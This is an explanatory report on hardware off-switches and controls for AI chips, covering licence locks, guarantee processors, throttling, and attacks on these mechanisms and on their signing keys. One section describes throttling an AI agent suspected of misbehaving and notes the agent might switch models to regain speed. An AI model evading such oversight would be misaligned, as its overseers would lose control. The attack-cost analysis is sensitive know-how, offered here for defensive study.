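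Other rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, are harder to check. Inspectors could read detailed logs afterwards, or software could estimate the type of work from patterns in power use and traffic. Another option is to limit developers to programming tools without the forbidden operations. Petrie and Aarne would put most research effort into a more ambitious method, in which the developer's software declares each operation and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check the declarations.

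This would take a fairly powerful guarantee processor, with perhaps 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 10 kilobytes a second per chip, the declarations from 100,000 chips would total a gigabyte every second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. The processors would have to share the analysis or keep short summaries, and Petrie and Aarne expect this to need significant research.

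### How it blocks work

The guarantee processor can hold back instructions or data, so the chip has nothing to work on. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the key only to approved chips. Other chips may receive the data but cannot read it, which limits how many chips can work together.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. Encrypting the traffic to its main memory as well would take a further 11%. They roughly guess that developers would accept an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it, so encrypting the fast links might be acceptable only under such regulations. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate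 of how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. This is enough if inspectors visit and discovering the tampering late does little harm. A tamper-responding enclosure destroys the chip before an intruder can reach the guarantee processor. Drilling through its walls changes the electrical properties of a fine wire mesh inside them, which sets off an alarm. The alarm could release a damaging voltage into the chip, permanently set thousands of antifuses, or ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a reactive material.

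An owner whose licence lapses by mistake can obtain another, but a false tamper alarm destroys the chip. A battery has to keep the sensors working while the chip is unplugged, or an intruder could cut the power before drilling. In the 2024 design, the alarm also goes off if the battery fails, so a flat battery could destroy an unplugged chip that nobody has tampered with.

Enclosing a chip also makes it harder to cool. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if an H100 had to shed its 700 watts through two centimetres of copper, the chip would be about 42°C hotter than the outer surface. Newer chips give off up to 1,200 watts. Cooling liquid could carry the heat to the enclosure wall, or air could pass through a metal-coated foam with no straight path for a tool.

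A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but repairs would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't easily replace a faulty part if opening the enclosure destroys every chip inside. The manufacturer could include spare chips, at extra cost.

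A separate guarantee processor also lets smugglers divert AI chips before anyone has sealed them in an enclosure. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each AI chip cryptographically with its guarantee processor, so that the chip won't work without it. This would require changes to the AI chip itself, which a separate processor was partly meant to avoid.

### A licence as one rule among many

With FlexHEG, the rules could require an operating licence only for computations above a certain size, or a licence could give a trusted owner a higher limit than other owners have.

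A licence could also cover a particular workload. Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement in which chips exchange data at full speed only within small clusters, and links to the outside are too slow for large-scale training. A regulator could sign an approved workload, such as running a model known to be safe, and the guarantee processor would lift the limit while the chip ran it. A developer who updated a model every week would need a new signature every week, and the regulator would have to judge each new version, which is much harder than checking whether a customer is in good standing.

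Owners might also keep limited use of their chips after a licence expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a permanent set of basic rules that restricts only the size of clusters. A hospital with a few dozen chips could then keep working through a dispute or a long network failure, but a thief could also keep running a stolen model on that many chips. Because owners would have a permanent right to use the basic rules, nobody could fix a security flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation.

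The rules can be updated, but the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the named parties have signed it, for example three out of five. To stop owners from ignoring an unwelcome update, each licence names the oldest version of the rules it allows. An owner could still delay a new rule until the current licence expired.

### What the guarantee processor could reveal

A security block needs only a signature and a count, while a guarantee processor may have access to a developer's model weights, training data and customers' messages, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

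FlexHEG would do the checking inside the enclosure. The guarantee processor would send out only a short signed statement, for example that a model's training took fewer than 10^26 operations, and the owner could review the statement first. If the chip enforces the rule itself, it may not need to report anything. Anyone could inspect the design and software, and auditors could scan randomly chosen processors to confirm that they match the published design.

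This protects privacy only as long as the software has no serious flaws, and the software becomes more complicated as it has to judge more kinds of work. Some versions would also deliberately reveal more. In one, each cluster would have to report which chips it contained and wait for an outside body to approve them before starting work.

Mistakes could also expose secrets. If the guarantee processor blocks a lawful training run, the developer may have to show someone the run to prove it is lawful. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the error with a harmless example, but that might take days, while thousands of chips stood idle.

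### How far FlexHEG has got

The 2024 report describes work on a demonstration model made from off-the-shelf parts, at less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By 2025, a FlexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail, but a guarantee processor would need other inputs too, and power readings alone cannot block work.

Petrie and Aarne also set out a plan for an outside group to build a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If the result fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for chipmakers to build it into new products. They aimed to have it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed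 FlexHEG among the designs that require R&D.

### Slowing AI models down

The Princeton study, from July 2026, deals with an AI agent that may be misbehaving on chips its operator is entitled to use. The people watching the agent will often be unsure whether it is misbehaving. Ma and Forzani argue that a full shutdown suits only a threat that is both certain and severe, whereas operators can slow the agent more or less depending on how worried they are. Slowing the agent gives people more time to investigate. The agent could regain speed by switching to a simpler model, but Ma and Forzani would count that as a success because a simpler model is less capable.

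They restrict the chip's memory rather than its arithmetic circuits, because changing those circuits would mean redesigning the cores. They tested this on a detailed simulation of the A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100, running calculations typical of three language models. Three of the restrictions affect the L2 cache, a fast store that all the chip's cores use. The fourth affects a smaller store inside each core, called shared memory.

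The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one eighth of normal, or when the delay is eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Restriction | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost generating text | Time to settle, in clock cycles | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| L2 cache sends data less often | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 | 10,400 |
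| Fewer simultaneous requests to shared memory | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | None |
| Longer delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | No figure | 10,680 |

All four together would need about 26,000 flip-flops, a tiny addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. They would also act almost at once, since 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake.

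### Why reading and writing slow down differently

A language model processes a prompt in large batches of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens, so it has plenty of arithmetic to do while it waits for more data. A longer memory delay therefore barely slows this stage, but a smaller cache does slow it, because the chip keeps losing data it is about to reuse and has to fetch it again from slower memory.

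The model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the weights again, but it does little arithmetic with each weight. The cores soon run out of work and wait for data, so any extra delay slows them directly. A smaller cache makes little difference because the chip reuses little of the data in it.

If the chip only lengthened the delay, an operator could exploit this difference by generating text for many more users at once, which would keep the cores busier during the delay. In the simulation, the delay lost most of its effect once the chip was processing somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens together. A chip would therefore need at least two kinds of restriction. Ma and Forzani found that most pairs of restrictions slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, although a few slowed it more.

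The restrictions did much less harm to other software. Ma and Forzani ran six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. Only one slowed down substantially, and it also relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

### What the study leaves open

Nobody has tested these restrictions on a manufactured chip. The study covers only the use of trained models, so it provides no evidence about training. It assumes that an attacker who has the chip cannot alter its circuits, although altering them is the main thing a smuggler or a hostile state would try to do.

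The slowdown also needs a trigger, which Ma and Forzani take as given. A detector on the chip could provide it, but this depends on advances in understanding what AI models are doing internally. A signed message from outside could also trigger the slowdown, but somebody could block it, as with a remote "off" command. An expired licence could trigger the slowdown instead, as in RAND's offline licensing.

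After a successful slowdown, the AI is still running. At a fifth of its normal speed, an agent would need up to five hours for work that used to take one, and less if it spends much of its time waiting for other computers. An operator with five times as many chips could serve as many requests as before, though each answer would still be slow. If training slowed by the same 80%, 10,000 H100s would take about two months instead of 12 days to complete a run of 10^25 operations.

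### Comparing the three approaches

| | Full stop | Workload rules (FlexHEG) | Throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | When the remaining allowance runs out, which may take hours or days | Immediate for work the rules already forbid, but up to a full licence period for a new rule | Under a millisecond in simulation, once the chip has accepted the trigger |
| Harm to lawful work | Stops everything on the chip | Mistaken blocks, encryption costs and chips lost to false tamper alarms | Slows lawful AI work too, but most other software much less |
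| What people must trust | The authoriser and the lock | The parties who approve the rules, the software that applies them, the guarantee processor and the enclosure | Whoever or whatever detects the threat, and the circuits that carry out the slowdown |

A full stop suits stolen chips and covert projects, because there is no lawful work on those chips to protect. Workload rules suit an agreement between rivals who want to limit one kind of AI development and keep using their chips for everything else. But these rules are the hardest option to engineer, and both sides would have to trust a processor that can read their secrets.

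Throttling makes most sense as a first response to an AI agent, and it could make up for the delay before a licence expires. If an authoriser refused to renew a one-day licence and also cut the chips to a fifth of their speed, the chips could do less than five hours' worth of normal work before they stopped. If someone blocked the throttling message, the chips would run at full speed, but only until the licence expired.

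## How well the lock resists someone who owns the chip

A full stop, a workload rule and a slowdown all fail if the chip's owner can disable the circuit that enforces them. The maker of a locked chip hands it to the person it has to restrain, so the maker can't guard it or watch for intruders as a bank can with its servers. The owner can examine the chip in private for months, with any instrument they can buy or borrow, and the maker can't correct a mistake in the silicon once it has left the factory. A project with 10,000 chips could ruin 100 of them while working out how to disable the circuit, and lose only 1% of its computing power.

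### The attacks and Petrie's defences

Petrie's September 2025 paper lists seven kinds of attack on the chip itself and proposes countermeasures for each. None of the countermeasures appear to have been tested on a real chip.

An attacker may look for gaps in the design's logic, such as a way to reuse an old licence or a route through the chip that no block controls. The unique nonces and the audit of the chip's layout described earlier are meant to close these gaps.

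An attacker can also briefly disturb the chip, through its power supply or with a laser, to try to make a circuit accept an invalid licence. The effect is temporary, which limits its value. Even if the fault set a block's 47-bit counter to its maximum, the block would run for only about 39 hours before the attacker had to succeed again. Keeping 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each running this way would take about 71 successful faults per second.

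The greater danger is a single disturbance that upsets many blocks at once. Petrie therefore proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times. Detectors in the blocks would also reset the allowance when they sensed a disturbance. However, an oversensitive detector would stop an honest owner's chip whenever the power flickered.

A focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can cut and join connections inside a finished chip, can alter the chip permanently. Petrie argues that the most advanced chips have features too small for the most common of these instruments, but a state laboratory may have better ones. Designers could make editing harder by giving each block several counters, so that one cut would not be enough, or by hiding some blocks inside the stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

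The number of blocks on each chip matters even if the instrument is good enough. Suppose one edit takes ten minutes (an invented figure) and never fails. If each chip had one block, a project could open 10,000 chips on a single machine in about 70 days. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the work would be a thousand times greater however long an edit really takes. At ten minutes per edit, it would take about 190 machines running day and night for a year. A covert group would struggle to obtain and hide that many machines, though a government might manage it.

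Only the variants with AES keys or stored random digits contain secrets worth extracting. Their circuits should take the same time and draw similar power whatever the secret is, because an attacker can measure both from outside.

The remaining attacks do not involve the owner working on the chip. Someone in the design team or the factory could weaken the blocks before the chip is sold, and a mathematician or a quantum computer could break the signature method. Petrie proposes audits and dismantling sample chips to guard against tampering, and combining cryptographic methods to guard against a break in the signature method.

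### When the attacker's advantage is reversed

Petrie's claim that thousands of blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage holds only if a single success opens very little.

| Attack | What one success opens |
|---|---|
| Induced fault | One block until its allowance runs out, unless the same disturbance reaches many blocks |
| Circuit editing | One block, permanently |
| Extracted secret | One block, if every block has its own secret |
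| Unguarded path | The same part of every chip with that layout |
| Flaw in the random number generator | Every block with that generator, for an owner who has saved enough old licences |
| Tampering in design or manufacture | Every chip that contains the change |
| Broken cryptography or a stolen signing key | Every block that relies on that method or key |

The claim is sound for the first three rows and fails for the other four. A simple formula shows how much the difference matters. Let *c* be the chance that the attacker finds a weakness common to all the blocks, *p* the chance of opening one block cleanly without such a weakness, and *n* the number of blocks:

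*chance of opening the whole chip = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ*

Suppose an attacker uses the earlier tool, which works 99% of the time, and the chance *c* of a common weakness is 5%. The attack then succeeds about 99% of the time against one block, 5.004% against 1,000 blocks and 5% against 10,000. Adding blocks beyond the first thousand makes almost no difference, and only a smaller *c* would reduce the attacker's chances much further.

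Mixing different kinds of block can reduce *c*. If a chip had three kinds, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of all three failing together would be one in 8,000. But the same engineers would probably design all three with the same software, and the same factory would make them, so the flaws would not be fully independent. The true chance would be between one in 8,000 and one in 20.

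Repetition also protects less against an attacker who improves with practice. A tool that ruins one circuit in 10,000, instead of one in 100, would open all the blocks in about 90% of attempts on a chip with 1,000 blocks, and in about 37% on a chip with 10,000. Petrie's argument therefore holds only if edits remain unreliable even after the attacker has spoiled a few hundred chips, and no published experiment measures this.

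### The record of secure hardware

The history of chips built to keep secrets gives a rough idea of how large *c* and *p* might be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how states could check each other's AI work, draws on 18 expert interviews. One hardware security expert said that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a device or part of a chip devoted to protecting keys, they had broken its guarantees. Baker and colleagues also cite several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated leading companies' protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies.

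Experts say locks like this have a mixed record against people who own the device. Owners once routinely removed Apple's restrictions from iPhones, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Several of these experts recommended adding security modules to AI chips, because a circuit with one simple job is easier to protect than a large processor with many.

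The strongest enclosures have done better than the expert's remark suggests. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and no public record of anyone breaking them. Researchers have broken an older IBM device of the same type. The makers publish little about how the current devices work, so the lack of known breaks may be partly because few outsiders have examined them.

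A public contest provides more direct evidence. In August 2024, the British computer maker Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350, a small processor with built-in defences against induced faults. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, four entrants succeeded by the end of the year, all with physical access to the chip, and a team the company had hired found another weakness. In a research paper also titled *Security through Transparency*, several of the people involved (Muench, Cullen and colleagues) stress that the attacks worked despite defences designed to stop them.

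Petrie relies on fault detectors and random timing, and Raspberry Pi's conclusions bear on both. The company lowered its estimates of how well its detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults reliably when their timing was uncertain, and how much a laser attack would cost. The hired team also found that an attacker could measure the chip's random delays from outside. One entry came close to reading the type of antifuse memory in which two of Petrie's variants store their secrets, although the attackers had not tested their method on other chips. These results suggest that a designer should not count on detectors and random delays to make up for having few blocks, though they do not show that anyone could cause faults in 1,000 separate blocks at once.

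Raspberry Pi's hardened version of AES, a narrower defence, has fared better. In July 2025, the company challenged the public to extract the key by measuring the RP2350 chip's power use. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off one of the main protections and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. This is encouraging for Petrie's AES variant, though the contest tested just one kind of attack and offered a prize of only $20,000.

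Confidential computing also failed against physical attacks in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers extracted secrets by placing a device between a server and its main memory. WireTap, also from 2025, broke the server version of Intel's SGX in a similar way, according to a reference in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Permanently fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires new hardware. According to *TEE Anchor*, a well-guarded data centre resists such attacks because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. This protects a cloud company's customers, but an off-switch has to withstand the data centre's operator, who already has that access.

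These attacks would not directly unlock Petrie's blocks, since each block keeps its key and allowance inside the chip. They matter more when the authoriser renews a licence only after receiving signed reports of what the machines have been doing, because an owner who extracts the secret behind the signatures can send false reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting such a secret from a line of AMD server processors with software alone, so an attacker could repeat the attack on other machines without a laboratory.

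### What it costs to open the ten-thousandth chip

Nearly all of this record concerns people who set out to break one device. That is the right test for a chip that protects a secret, because a thief needs to steal a secret only once. An off-switch protects the use of the hardware, so opening one chip gains only that chip, and Petrie's covert project needs at least 10,000. The measure of the lock's strength is therefore the average cost of each chip that works after the attack:

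*cost per working chip = research cost ÷ number of working chips + (chip price + cost of attempt) ÷ share of chips that survive*

Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that finding a way to break the lock costs $50 million. In one case, the attacker discovers a flaw that unlocks every chip at no further cost. In the other, each chip needs $50,000 of laboratory work, which destroys half of them.

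| | 100 working chips | 10,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw opens every chip | $530,000 each, $53 million in total | $35,000 each, $350 million in total |
| Laboratory work on each chip | $660,000 each, $66 million in total | $165,000 each, $1.65 billion in total |

The two attacks cost nearly the same for 100 chips, but for 10,000 the laboratory method costs almost five times as much and exceeds the whole budget of Petrie's $1 billion project. A researcher who opens a single locked chip therefore shows very little about whether the lock works, because that depends on how much less the next chip would cost to open.

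The sums explain why Petrie's 2024 firmware paper prioritises cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips over delicate ones that need expensive equipment. By this measure, a firmware lock belongs in the first row of the table as soon as someone finds a flaw in a signed version of the firmware, as happened with the mining limiter on Nvidia's gaming cards.

Petrie and Aarne consider such a lock secure enough if breaking it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. While older, unlocked chips are for sale, their price sets a practical limit on how strong the lock needs to be, since nobody will spend $165,000 on opening an H100 if an unlocked one costs $60,000. Extra strength becomes useful only as unlocked chips grow scarce.

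A government can afford the $1.65 billion and may value the chips far above their market price. Nobody knows how much it would actually have to spend. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. That cost is the most important figure in the argument about off-switches, and measuring it would require a manufactured chip and a team trying to break it.

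### Testing before manufacture

Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies seldom ask leading laboratories to attack their products. At the time of their study, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, whereas someone who could unlock 10,000 stolen H100s would gain hardware worth $300 million.

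Petrie wants the lock tested by auditors and attackers with no ties to the chipmakers, because a manufacturer has reasons to keep the lock cheap and avoid inconveniencing customers. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or tests by intelligence agencies, after pilot projects and before mass production. Testing before mass production matters because a flaw found later could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

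A contest like Raspberry Pi's would show whether a block can fail. To measure how hard it is to unlock chips at scale, the organisers would have to give each team perhaps 100 chips and record the time, equipment and losses for each.

Engineers can also look for mistakes in the design before the chip is manufactured. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that design flaws can go unnoticed until the chips are in use, and that finding them still depends on laborious simulation. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit behaves as specified, is much more practical for a security block with tens of thousands of transistors than for a chip with 80 billion. Such a proof would cover the circuit's logic but not its response to a laser attack.

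### Imaging sampled chips

An audited design is no help if the factory builds something else. Inspectors can check by taking finished chips apart layer by layer, photographing each layer under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the approved layout. This destroys the chips, so they can examine only a sample. If a share *f* of the chips contains a change that inspectors would recognise, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *k* chips is:

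*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If an insider had altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, and testing it would destroy $9 million worth of H100s. If the insider had altered only 100 chips, the same sample would miss them 97% of the time. Sampling therefore suits the off-switch's purpose, because it is good at finding tampering on the scale a large covert project would need. A change to the masks that print the circuits would be even easier to find, because it would appear in every chip.

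Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only the part of a chip that matters for security. That would work for a single security module, but Petrie's blocks lie all over the chip, so inspectors would have to image nearly the whole chip. Imaging also can't reveal a weakness in the approved design itself, because the images would match the plans. Petrie and Aarne worry that, in agreements between states, a government that helps design the lock might add a subtle flaw that only its own engineers know how to use.

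### Inspections as a backstop

Once the chips are in use, inspectors can look for any on which the lock no longer works. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who don't care whether they are caught. A company under domestic regulation is normally covert. It would have to keep the secret among a few trusted employees, although dozens of people at Volkswagen were involved in cheating emissions tests. Random inspections would limit the company to tampering that is hard to see, or to tampering with a small number of chips that it could plausibly report as lost.

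By the same formula, if a company had unlocked 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a random check of 30 would include an unlocked one about 96% of the time. Inspectors would then have to recognise it. An edit inside a chip is invisible from outside, and Petrie's blocks have no enclosure of their own that would show damage. Seals or cameras around the chip would help. Inspectors could also test the lock without opening anything, by withholding licences from the sampled chips and checking whether they stopped on time.

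Ansari argues that the appropriate standard for AI hardware is that tampering should leave evidence, as it does under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, and that nobody should promise to make tampering impossible. This standard works only if inspectors can enter and someone acts on what they find. It does not cover secret sites, since inspectors can at best notice that chips are missing from where they should be. It also gives no protection against a government that has openly seized a data centre, where the only remaining obstacle is the cost of opening each chip.

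## Who holds the keys, and what happens if they fail or are abused

Inspections and seals can keep an owner from escaping the lock, but they don't protect against the authoriser, which can stop every chip it licenses by ceasing to sign authorisations. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents through hardware, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, whether a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives. Petrie leaves open who should approve licences and on what grounds. The signing service needs as much scrutiny as the circuits because a locked chip can be no more reliable than the service that authorises it.

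### If someone steals or destroys the keys

A thief with a copy of the signing key can issue any number of valid licences. Honest owners would notice nothing, because the authoriser would still have the key and keep signing their licences. The authoriser might not notice either until inspectors found a chip running after its licence had been refused.

Petrie would keep the key in a certified hardware security module, which signs messages internally so that nobody can copy the key as a file. An intruder who took over the computers around the module could still get it to sign licences. If the nonces are random, the intruder could license only chips that have already sent out their current nonces, and those chips would stop soon after the authoriser regained control, provided that each has a cap on its allowance. If the nonces are predictable, or the licences are numbered files as in the firmware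 version, the intruder could sign several years' worth of licences in one night.

Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage only if different staff kept them in different places, since a thief who finds ten keys in one vault can unlock the chips in all ten batches.

If a fire or an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would use up their remaining allowance and never run again. Nobody could give them a new key if the old public key was in mask ROM. If the equivalent of 15 million H100s sold by January 2026 had all depended on one key, losing it would have disabled about $450 billion worth of hardware, at $30,000 per H100.

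Petrie's remedy is to keep encrypted backups in distant places, each with strict physical security, but every full copy is another target for thieves. The 2024 FlexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues still listed stolen and deleted keys among questions for further research.

### Three signatures out of five

Group signing reduces the risk of both theft and loss. In a three-of-five scheme, five parties each hold a share of the private key, and any three of them, but no fewer, can sign a licence.

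Suppose the key to be split is 7, as in the earlier RSA example. A trusted device picks a curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives the five parties its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three parties can recover the key by working backwards. Their values rise by 5 and then by 7, and on a curve of this type the rises grow by a constant amount, here 2. The previous rise was therefore 3, so the value at *x* = 0 is 7. Two parties who know only 10 and 15 cannot identify the key, because a curve of this type can pass through both values from any starting number. Real schemes use remainders and very large numbers so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

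Reassembling the key would give someone a chance to copy it. With a threshold signature, each party uses its share to calculate part of the signature, and three of these parts combine into a full signature that the chip checks in the usual way. Petrie's example of a quorum is a multisignature, in which each party has its own key and the chip requires several signatures. This is simpler, but each security block must store all five public keys, and if they are in mask ROM, nobody can replace a party. Threshold shares can pass to new parties, although three former parties who secretly kept their old shares could still sign together.

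If *k* of *n* parties must sign, then:

*parties that must collude to issue a forbidden licence = k*

*parties that must refuse or fail to halt every chip = n − k + 1*

With three of five, both numbers are three. The table compares the possible rules for five parties, assuming that each party has a 1% chance per year of losing its share to a thief and a separate 1% chance of being unable to sign. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the parties' failures as independent.

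| Signatures needed | Must collude to issue a forbidden licence | Must refuse or fail to halt every chip | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that too few parties can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

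If each key-holder had a 1-in-100 chance of failing and the same chance of abusing its key, requiring three of five to sign would make both risks about a thousand times smaller than with a single key-holder, provided the risks were independent. The real gain would be smaller. If all five parties bought the same security module or ran the same software, one flaw could affect them all. The parties also couldn't examine each licence by hand, because a million chips might need 23,000 signatures a second. Their servers would approve customers from a list, and if the parties shared that list, anyone who could alter it would control the licences without any of the parties colluding. To prevent this, each party would need to keep its own list and check changes independently.

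If a licence needs three of five signatures, three parties from one alliance are in effect a single party, because together they can issue or refuse every licence. Among rivals, a government that discovers a breach also has to persuade two others to withhold their signatures. For any one government to be able to block licences alone, all five signatures must be required, but then an outage, a hacker or a change of government in any of the five countries could stop all the chips.

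### When a licence doesn't arrive

An attacker can stop chips without a key by keeping the signing service offline until the chips' allowances run out. With three-of-five signing, the attacker would have to keep three of the five parties offline. Petrie's defences against this are the longer licences and emergency delivery routes described earlier.

Recovery could also be slow. If a long outage stopped a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, restarting them would take a billion licences. A service built for 23,000 signatures a second would need about 12 hours to issue them. The authoriser should therefore have far more capacity than ordinary renewals require and decide in advance whose chips restart first.

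Petrie's analysis covers stolen keys, destroyed keys and cut networks, but not mistaken refusals of authorisation. These could easily be the most frequent failure, since a wrong serial number in a theft report is enough to cause one. If 10,000 H100s cost $30,000 each and last five years, wrongly stopping them for a day wastes about $164,000 of their purchase price, plus the cost of staff, buildings and delayed work.

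The authoriser could reduce the harm by warning customers before their last licence ends and by continuing to renew licences during an appeal. It could make exceptions to these renewals for chips reported stolen and for emergencies. Front companies for smugglers would appeal too, and could keep computing after being caught until their appeals were decided.

### What leaves a closed data centre

Some owners keep a data centre off the internet so that nothing can leak out. Petrie and colleagues suggest that these owners can bring licences in safely through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Their FlexHEG design would also let owners review anything that leaves. But no reviewer could rule out data hidden in the nonces (random numbers used once) that Petrie's security blocks send out.

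A computer that the owner trusts could use the Merkle tree described earlier to combine the nonces from the entire site into one 32-byte fingerprint and send out only that. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, this would reduce the data leaving the site from 1.2 terabytes a year to about 23 kilobytes.

Ordinary requests also reveal how many chips a site has and when they restart. If the allowance counts operations, the requests may show how busy the chips are. A rival could use this to estimate the size of a company's next training run, and a foreign government could learn about a military project. A single fingerprint for the whole site would hide the number of chips, even from the authoriser. A front company could then add nonces from smuggled chips unnoticed, so the authoriser would need inspectors to count the chips on site.

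### The political objection

All these remedies assume that the keyholders want the system to work. The political objection is that they may not, and that nobody should hold such power.

A government that controlled the authoriser could switch off another country's AI chips by not renewing their licences. Within one licence period, hospitals, banks, laboratories and armed forces that relied on the chips would be unable to use them. The government could blame a technical fault, and the other country could neither sign its own licences nor quickly replace the chips.

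The threat alone might force an ally to give way in a trade dispute or support a war. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes American power to track and disable chips as an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States. Most other countries would be subject to this power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with graphics processors, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of these processors. It also cites a 2024 warning by Lennart Heim, a lead author on Sastry and colleagues' paper, that a remote off-switch would deter even allies from adopting the chips.

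The same power would be dangerous at home. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that licences leave room for discretion, unlike a rule covering every chip, which is hard to use against one person or company. An official could refuse a licence to a newspaper or political group because the government disliked its lawful speech, and give a more respectable reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would allow refusals based on "current risk levels", among other grounds, and a hostile official could interpret that phrase very broadly. If chipmakers administered the licences, as Sastry and colleagues describe, a manufacturer could delay renewals for a customer designing a competing chip.

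Hackers would have reason to attack the authoriser, whether for ransom or to prepare for a war. An attacker must defeat thousands of security blocks to start one chip that has been refused authorisation, but may be able to stop every chip with a single successful attack on the signing service. Group signing raises the number of signers an attacker must disable, but only to three in a three-of-five scheme.

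### Nvidia's statement and China's summons

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made several of these points in a company blog post. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) linked the post to events a few days earlier, when China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company. In the post, Nvidia calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company argues that the law rightly requires companies to fix weaknesses in their products, as the industry did after researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, and should not make them add new ones.

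The post also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, through which the US National Security Agency offered strong encryption that the government could unlock. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and its existence undermined users' confidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because a licence-signing key doesn't decrypt messages, but with an off-switch users would also have to trust a central store of keys.

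Nvidia's post likens a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A licence lock is arguably harsher, because the car wouldn't start without regular permission from the dealer. The post's warnings about secret backdoors don't apply to a lock that the maker has announced and documented. Most proposals concern AI chips in data centres, so they wouldn't affect the CT scanners and casino machines on Nvidia's list of uses. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because it wanted to reassure Chinese buyers. It later planned to make some cloud companies outside the United States use its location tracking, but this doesn't contradict the post, since tracking leaves a chip running.

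China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoor risks in its H20 chips about two weeks after Washington let the company resume selling them to China, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that the regulator's statement cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement also referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator demanded explanations and supporting documents under laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

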